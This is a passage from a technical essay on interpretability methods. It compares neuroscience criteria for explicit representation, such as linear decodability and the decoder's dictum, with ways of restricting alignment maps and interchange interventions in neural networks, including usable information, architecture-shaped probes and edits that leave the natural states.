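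Much of an alignment map's apparent complexity makes no difference to interchange interventions. An interchange intervention copies a whole block, so any recoding inside the block cancels out when the map is inverted. A RevNet can therefore be highly non-linear within its blocks and still make exactly the same swaps as a rotation. A fair measure of complexity would depend only on how the map separates the blocks.

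The theorem removes these duplicates but doesn't choose between maps that make different swaps. Zaghw and colleagues assume the blocks and their match to concepts, and the map in the triviality proof also comes with blocks. Combining their theorem with results on block identifiability, which show that certain methods can recover blocks from data up to the permitted changes, could narrow the choice much further. One such result covers additive decoders, which build each data point as a sum of contributions from separate blocks. If a network's hidden states met the conditions of such a result, the data would determine the blocks without reference to the algorithm under test, and the researcher would only have to match blocks to variables. Whether the hidden states of language models meet these conditions is an open question. Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between small autoencoders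 trained on synthetic data, and the intended effects approximately survived.

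## Linear decodability as a mark of explicit representation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ask whether a single neuron could read a variable from the activity of the neurons that feed into it. Like block identifiability, this criterion doesn't depend on the algorithm under test. Neuroscientists needed such a criterion because they could infer little about what a brain area does from the amount of information in it.

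About a million ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain, so everything the brain learns from a glimpse is already in their activity. By the data-processing inequality, later areas can only lose some of that information or rearrange it. Yet it is hard to tell whose face is in view from the activity of the ganglion cells. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) argues that the information is there but "badly formatted", and that the visual system's main job is to change the format.

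### Two curves that no plane separates

If each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, every image corresponds to a point. As Joe turns his head, the point traces a curve, and Sam's face traces another. Faces also vary in size, position and lighting, which turns the curves into higher-dimensional curved surfaces that DiCarlo and Cox call object manifolds. Joe's and Sam's manifolds can be so tangled that no flat boundary separates them, even if they don't touch.

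Three neurons are enough to show this. Let $t$ be the angle of the head, running from 0 to $2\pi$, and measure each firing rate relative to some baseline, so that it can be negative:

$$\text{Joe: } (\cos t,\; \sin t,\; t), \qquad \text{Sam: } (-\cos t,\; -\sin t,\; t).$$

The curves are the two strands of a double helix. At any angle the two faces are 2 units apart, so the activity always identifies the face. But Joe's curve passes through $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2\pi)$, and the point halfway between them, $(1, 0, \pi)$, is on Sam's curve. Any plane with both of Joe's points on one side also has Sam's point on that side.

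The curves separate if we turn the first two coordinates back by the angle stored in the third:

$$x' = x\cos z + y\sin z, \qquad y' = -x\sin z + y\cos z, \qquad z' = z.$$

Joe's curve becomes the straight line $(1, 0, t)$ and Sam's becomes $(-1, 0, t)$, so the plane $x' = 0$ separates them. This step is non-linear because the amount of turning depends on $z$. It is invertible, so it neither adds nor removes information.

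The third coordinate still gives the angle of the head. DiCarlo and Cox prefer this arrangement to the textbook ideal, in which neurons at the end of the visual pathway respond only to identity, so all images of Joe collapse into a single point. Flattened curves support recognition and preserve pose, position and size for other uses.

The untwisting is a non-linear alignment map. A researcher who allowed any invertible map could find identity in the retina, but could not then describe what the rest of the visual system accomplishes.

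### Evidence from the visual cortex

In primates, signals for object recognition pass through the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, taking roughly 20 milliseconds at each stage. DiCarlo and Cox describe a 2005 study in which Hung and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons in macaques. Less than 300 milliseconds after an image appeared, the classifiers could accurately identify the object's category despite changes in its position and size. Non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better.

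The same linear classifiers failed on the same number of simulated V1 neurons. This is good evidence that the classifiers weren't doing the recognition by themselves. It is weaker evidence about V1, because the neurons were simulated and 200 is a tiny sample of V1, which has about a hundred times as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells.

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared neurons in V4 and IT. The two populations encoded natural images with similar fidelity, but IT was better at discriminating objects across changes in position, scale and context. This is consistent with the information changing more in format than in amount between the two areas. IT was also much more sensitive to image scrambling, so its greater tolerance didn't come from responding to all images alike.

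A linear readout can also recover a property that single recording sites leave ambiguous. In V4, natural-looking texture usually raises the response, but at most sites a change in contrast can cancel the increase. Suppose one site responds with $T + 2C$ and another with $2T + C$, where $T$ is texture and $C$ is contrast. Neither response alone gives the texture, but twice the second minus the first is $3T$. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) showed this on a larger scale with recordings from macaques. After the researchers projected out the direction for contrast, a linear decoder could reliably tell low-contrast textures from high-contrast noise.

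### Information that is one step away

The reason for using linear decoders is that a neuron does something similar. In the simplest model, it multiplies each input rate $r_i$ by the strength $w_i$ of the connection, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i > \theta.$$

After the untwisting, a neuron with weights $(1, 0, 0)$ and a threshold of 0 fires for Joe and not for Sam, whatever the angle of the head. No choice of weights and threshold would achieve this before the untwisting. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) therefore treat information as explicit if it can be read out linearly. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) uses a slightly broader definition, in which a representation is explicit if biological neurons can decode its content in a single step. The same argument is made for linear alignment maps,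 based on what the next layer of an artificial network can read.

The definition has to apply to one reading neuron at a time. As Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note, a set of linear decoders can copy the whole code, so together they keep all of its information. For example, two neurons that each copy one of two bits together preserve the XOR of the bits, but neither neuron outputs it.

The link between explicitness and ease of use is older than these methods. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed constant-time processing as the criterion, so that information is explicit if the time needed to retrieve it doesn't grow with the size of the representation. For example, decimal and base 3 notation carry the same information about a number but make different parts of it explicit. In decimal, the last digit shows whether a number is even, however long the number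 is, but checking whether it is divisible by 3 takes all the digits. In base 3, twelve is written 110, and the final 0 shows that it is divisible by 3, but checking whether it is even requires adding the digits.

Counting information as explicit whenever it can be recovered in constant time is too lenient for a system with a fixed number of stages. The visual system gets from the retina to an object's identity in a few stages, so identity would count as explicit in the retina too. Similarly, every variable that a later layer of a feed-forward network computes would count as explicit in the earlier layers. Linear decodability is stricter because it allows only one step, which must be linear.

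Even so, a yes-or-no test of explicitness fits the visual system poorly, since the untangling happens gradually. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) starts from Kirsh's contrast between judging explicitness by a representation's structure and judging it by the processes that use it. It proposes an intermediate view in which explicitness is a matter of degree.

### Signals that only the experimenter reads

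Researchers who decode a property from a brain area often conclude that the area represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the principle behind this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Most of their examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel is typically more than 2 millimetres across and contains many neurons.

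Neuroscientists already distrusted powerful non-linear classifiers, for the same reason language researchers distrusted powerful probes. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "greedy" too, because they exploit any difference that separates the experimental conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use.

Part of the problem is that linear decoders can overfit. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that when there are more measurement channels than conditions, and the data are noisy, some linear boundary is sure to separate the training data perfectly. With 200 voxels and 100 noisy patterns, this is true for any way of dividing the patterns into two groups. Testing on new data reveals this overfitting, but it can't show whether the brain uses a difference that is real and repeatable.

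The orientation of stripes may be such a case. Neurons in V1 that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns, and a voxel is too coarse to resolve them. Yet linear classifiers decode orientation from V1 voxels very well. Proposed explanations include uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in V1's large-scale map of the visual field, and responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when an area is known to represent the property, the classifier may be using some other trace of it.

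Motion is a clearer example, because decoding accuracy ranks the visual areas in the wrong order. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion. But Seymour and colleagues reported in 2009 that classifiers were 86% accurate in V1 and 65% accurate in V5/MT+. A later study traced this kind of result to a directional bias in the responses of areas V1 through V3 that V5/MT+ lacks.

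Decoding can also fail to detect information that neurons represent. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings in areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the areas nearest the front, single neurons strongly represented the identity of a face, but classifiers couldn't decode it from the fMRI signal.

Much of this trouble comes from blurred measurement, which doesn't affect artificial networks because researchers can record every activation exactly. But a classifier trained on an artificial network's activations can still use a difference that the network itself doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues showed this by recovering tense from networks whose task never required it.

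### Readers with other abilities

What counts as explicit also depends on what the reading neuron can do. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that no neuron is likely to receive input from all of V1, although a linear decoder usually does. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the response of a single neuron. In a second code, they differ by 0.1 in each of 100 neurons. The distance between the images is the same in both:

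$$\sqrt{1^2} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1.$$

If every neuron is equally noisy and the noise is independent, a decoder with access to all the neurons does equally well on both codes, but a neuron with only four inputs does not. In the first code, the distance it can use is 1 if the informative neuron is among the four and 0 otherwise. In the second code, the distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$.

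A rotation turns one of these codes into the other. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen imagine someone secretly rotating a set of V1 recordings. An electrophysiologist might no longer recognise the responses as coming from V1, but every linear decoding result would be unchanged. Treating all rotations as equivalent therefore assumes a reader with access to the whole population. That assumption is realistic for a densely connected layer of an artificial network but not for most of the cortex.

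Readers may also be non-linear. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, can combine signals non-linearly before they reach the cell body. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen consider a reader that responds most strongly when the input pattern $r$ is close to a preferred pattern $c$:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert r - c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If an input neuron fires at a rate of 0 for small objects, 5 for medium ones and 10 for large ones, a threshold on this rate can't single out the medium objects, because their rate lies between the other two. A reader with $c = 5$ and $\sigma = 2$ outputs 1 for medium objects and about 0.04 for the others, so it can detect "medium" in one step, while a linear reader can't.

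Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen accept that which information counts as explicit depends on the model of the reader. This weakens the case for linearity as a universal standard, but it doesn't make explicitness arbitrary, because biology, not the experimenter, determines what a given neuron can read. For an artificial network, the corresponding step would be to match the probe to the component that reads the hidden state.

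### From readable to read

When researchers call linearly decodable information explicit, they usually also assume that later neurons use it, an assumption Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe as tacit. Some researchers have tested this by relating decoding to behaviour. In 2007 Williams and colleagues scanned people who were judging the category of a shape. They could decode the category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, only when people answered correctly. This suggests that the information in the later area guided people's answers and the information in the early areas did not.

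Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting behaviour is still not enough, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They prefer tests based on a psychological model of how people make the judgement. Such a model predicts faster responses when the evidence is clearer, and some studies found faster responses when activity patterns were further from a classifier's boundary. This is harder to explain as an accident of the classifier, but an easily recognised image might produce clearer patterns in several areas, only one of which determines the response. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that these results settle the matter.

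Intervening on the neurons is a more direct test. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated small groups of direction-sensitive neurons in the MT area of monkeys. The stimulation shifted the animals' judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction. This is good evidence that MT contributes to judgements of motion, even though fMRI classifiers in humans did better with V1. In more recent experiments, disrupting activity in the visual cortex of primates caused deficits specific to particular objects.

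Electrical stimulation has the same weakness as steering a language model, since it may produce a pattern of activity that no image would. Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem by copying natural activity from one run to another, but this isn't feasible for a whole area of the cortex.

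## Whether the rest of the network could use what the map finds

Researchers who study artificial networks know every component that reads a hidden state and what it can compute, whereas neuroscientists have to guess what the neurons that read a brain area can do. These researchers could therefore restrict alignment maps without presupposing linearity, by counting a map only if the network's later computation could use what the map finds. In the probing literature, *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) had already pointed out that even if a probe of unlimited power decodes a property, the network may not be able to use that property.

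### Probes shaped like the network's own parts

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the hidden state. The probe copies the component's design but not its weights, so it estimates how much information the component could extract if it had been trained to do so. Under this principle, the probe for a final layer that turns weighted sums of the hidden state into probabilities should be linear, while probes for other components may take other forms.

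They applied it to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that can access several words at once. If a transformer uses grammar to relate words to each other, its heads are the obvious place to look. A head computes a weight for every pair of words from their hidden states $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)\cdot(Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

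The matrices $K$ and $Q$ reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers. The probe has the same formula and the same sizes, but its $K$ and $Q$ start out random and are trained to predict a sentence's syntax tree, the set of links between each word and the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. Training raises the probability of the correct tree.

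Pimentel and colleagues used a stronger neural parser to estimate that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention-shaped probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90%, from the best layer of BERT. The figures for the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa were 89% and 82%. When $K$ and $Q$ were forced to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, the best result fell to 23 bits. The earlier probes had therefore underestimated what a head could extract, because real heads don't have this constraint.

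The same probe did much worse on an untrained transformer with BERT's design, so the result isn't just due to the probe learning to parse. But when the researchers replaced the trained $K$ and $Q$ with those of BERT's own heads, no head produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Either several heads share the work, or BERT could use far more syntax in its attention than it does. The researchers acknowledge that what a component could extract is only an upper limit on what it does extract.

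### Information that a given reader can use

The gap between trained and untrained models can't be a gap in total information, since both kinds of model almost surely give different sentences different hidden states. To measure what differs, Pimentel and colleagues used a definition from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It replaces the all-powerful reader of ordinary information theory with a limited set of readers, $\mathcal{V}$:

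$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to $y$ after seeing $x$, and $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can achieve. Usable information is how much seeing $X$ lowers that loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

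Encryption shows how far total and usable information can differ. Let the message $m$ and the key $k$ each be a random bit, and let the ciphertext be $c = m \text{ XOR } k$. Someone who has both $c$ and $k$ has all 1 bit of information about the message. But a reader that can only take a weighted sum of $c$ and $k$ and turn it into a probability does best by answering 50% every time, so its usable information is 0. Decrypting the message raises this to 1 bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, although the data-processing inequality rules this out for total information. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used cipher that anyone could break with unlimited computing power.

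*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the definition to compare networks, and notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but little that a later model can use. The definition can also be used to explain what is wrong with an alignment map that "finds" a variable by decrypting it. But the amount of usable information depends on the reader. Two ReLU neurons can compute XOR, so a reader with one small hidden layer has 1 usable bit where the linear reader has none.

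### From reading to writing

An alignment map must be invertible, but a network component usually isn't. An attention head in BERT reduces 768 numbers to 64, and the original 768 can't be recovered from those 64. A researcher could still apply the principle by placing a variable's block among the directions that the head reads and treating all other directions as left over. This gives a linear map, because the head starts with a matrix multiplication. If $K$ can be any matrix, any subspace of up to 64 dimensions qualifies, so the principle only adds a limit on block size to the usual linear search.

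Using the head's actual weights is much stricter than applying the architectural principle alone, because it tests what the trained head does read. Makelov and colleagues did something like this when they split a direction in GPT-2 Small into the part that the name-copying heads read and the part that they do not read.

Neither version restricts the inverse, where the lookup table for XOR stores its answers. In that network, neuron $a$ holds the answer and neuron $b$ holds the first bit. The researcher could give the four inputs the codes $(a+3b,\; a+4b)$, so that a single neuron could compute either coordinate. Any two of these codes still differ in both coordinates, so swapping a coordinate between different inputs gives a point that no input produces. The inverse can send that point to a hidden state that gives the output the algorithm requires. Such a map can be linear except at 24 hidden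 states that no input produces, and its IIA is still 1.00.

Requiring that a neuron can read the variable's value would help a little. This excludes the rival algorithm whose variable is the second bit, because in this layer the second bit is the XOR of $a$ and $b$. It keeps the one whose variable is the first bit, even though the final layer ignores $b$.

### Edits that leave the natural states

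The earlier layers, which normally compute the hidden state, could provide a restriction on the inverse. An edit would then be acceptable only if it left the network in a state it could have reached on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues examine how often interventions violate this condition.

Even swapping the values of single neurons between natural states usually produces a state that isn't natural. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Such swaps always produce natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural. If the set of natural states is convex, it must therefore be a box with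 sides parallel to the axes.

They also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. With every method, the edited states were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was.

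Leaving the natural states can be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the right sign changes nothing. The harmful cases are those in which the edit switches on a pathway that is silent in normal runs. One of their examples is a layer with three ReLU neurons whose sum decides the class, with a positive sum meaning class A:

$$\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad \text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\quad \text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

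The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is 0 for all four states. Adding the average difference between the classes to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two neurons are still 0, but the third is now 0.5, so the network outputs A. The edit has the predicted effect, but through a neuron that normally plays no part in recognising A.

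An edit can also do damage that the test doesn't reveal. In their extension of this network, which adds a third class, C, and a context signal, the edited state produces A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. In normal runs, no signal below 1 produces C. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues don't have a general method for separating harmful cases from harmless ones, and they think whether a case is harmful depends on the claim being made. For example, a departure that doesn't affect a layer's output can still undermine a claim about individual neurons inside that layer.

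### A loss that favours natural states

Their remedy is to keep edited states close to natural ones during training, whether or not a departure would do harm. For each swap, they find natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. In hierarchical equality, if the first pair matches in the base and the second pair matches in the source, these are inputs in which both pairs match. The average hidden state for such inputs is the target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and the added term, the counterfactual latent loss, is

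$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\,\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}}).$$

In the DAS experiment on a language model, a small weight on this loss term reduced the distance from natural states without lowering the IIA. A variant applies the loss only to the variables' subspaces. In a test on a small network trained on artificial hidden states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, the ordinary loss gave a distance of 0.032 along the meaningful features and an IIA of 0.997, while the variant alone gave a distance of 0.007 and an IIA of 0.999.

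The new loss also helped when they trained a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Over 30 training runs, the distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group, and IIA was about 3.4 points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the data were artificial and the runs used three different training losses, which may have affected both the distance and the IIA.

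The target itself may be poor, because an average of natural states isn't necessarily natural. In the three-neuron example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three neurons are 0 at this average, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

Other researchers check for departures after the fact. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3 left states with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length. These figures offer limited reassurance, because states from different trials typically had cosine similarities between 0.997 and 1.000 at the same positions, so cosine similarity barely changes from one input to another. A better argument is that edits at a neighbouring token moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated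 confidence, so the size of the departure can't explain the effect by itself.

### Tables and parasites among natural states

Requiring natural states excludes the original XOR table, which sets $a$ to 5 or −5 when its natural values are 0 and 1, but the table is easy to repair. With base 00 and source 10, the algorithm that copies the first bit ends up with the values 1 and 0, so the inverse can send this swap to a point within 0.001 of the hidden state for input 10. Doing the same for the other swaps puts three swaps near each natural state. Every output is correct, and every edited state nearly matches the target that the counterfactual latent loss would set.

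The rival algorithm does just as well. It takes the second bit from the source, so the same swap should give 00, and the inverse sends the result to a point beside the state for 00. The loss can't be used to choose between the two algorithms because its targets come from whichever algorithm is being tested.

A preference for natural states therefore can't replace a limit on the map, but it can supplement one. The general linear map turned a difference of 0.2 into a change of 2 by moving a neuron that is 0 on every input. A check for natural states would reject that map without needing an arbitrary limit on how far a swap may stretch a difference.

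Parasite features are harder to detect because editing them may produce states that the model often reaches from other inputs. Sutter and colleagues still regard them as a special case of harmful divergence.

The counterfactual latent loss could help here because its targets are more specific than "some natural state". In the absurd algorithm where a subject's gender determines the verb, swapping in a feminine subject should give the hidden state of a sentence with a feminine subject. All the subjects are singular, so the model produces a singular verb from that state, but the algorithm requires a plural one. No map can therefore satisfy both losses.

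The carry in addition should cause a similar conflict. Prompts with and without a carry both sat in the part of the learned plane where the answer stays the same, so an edit that changes the answer has to move the state away from both groups. That move should be obvious when measured within the plane, but it could easily go unnoticed in a distance computed over all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's hidden state. Distance from natural states was also a poor guide to which patches relied on the pathways that Liu and Chen planted.

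### How much of the network counts as the reader

The largest problem with requiring that the network could use a variable is deciding which part of the network must be able to use it. A hidden state in the middle of a transformer has many layers after it. The part could be as small as a single weighted sum, which makes the requirement close to the linear requirement, or as large as everything after the hidden state.

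If the reader is the whole rest of the network and its weights may vary, most of the restriction disappears. In the encryption example, one small hidden layer was enough to raise the usable information from 0 bits to 1. Readers with many layers can extract nearly every property that the input determines. Pimentel and colleagues warn that measuring usable information may be vacuous when the set of readers resembles all of BERT. With readers that powerful, a low score might also mean only that training the probe failed.

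Holding the later layers' weights fixed doesn't help either. Those layers must then respond to the edited state as the algorithm predicts, and IIA already measures whether they do. The lookup table passes because the final layer responds correctly to every state the inverse supplies.

Counting only the next component as a possible reader is too strict for transformers. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the components between the heads that write the order of the names and the heads that read it may not use it. Counting every later component is too lenient, because together they read every direction of the residual stream. The researcher has to name a particular component, but usually learns which one matters only by working out much of the mechanism first.

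When researchers know how the rest of the network reads a hidden state, the principle can lead them to a better map than a linear one. Some of the small recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues remove tokens from their hidden state one at a time, and a probe that did the same succeeded where linear and generic non-linear probes failed. For the networks that couldn't remove tokens this way, the linear search worked better. In both cases, the suitable form of map followed from how the network reads its state, which the researchers knew independently of any alignment score.
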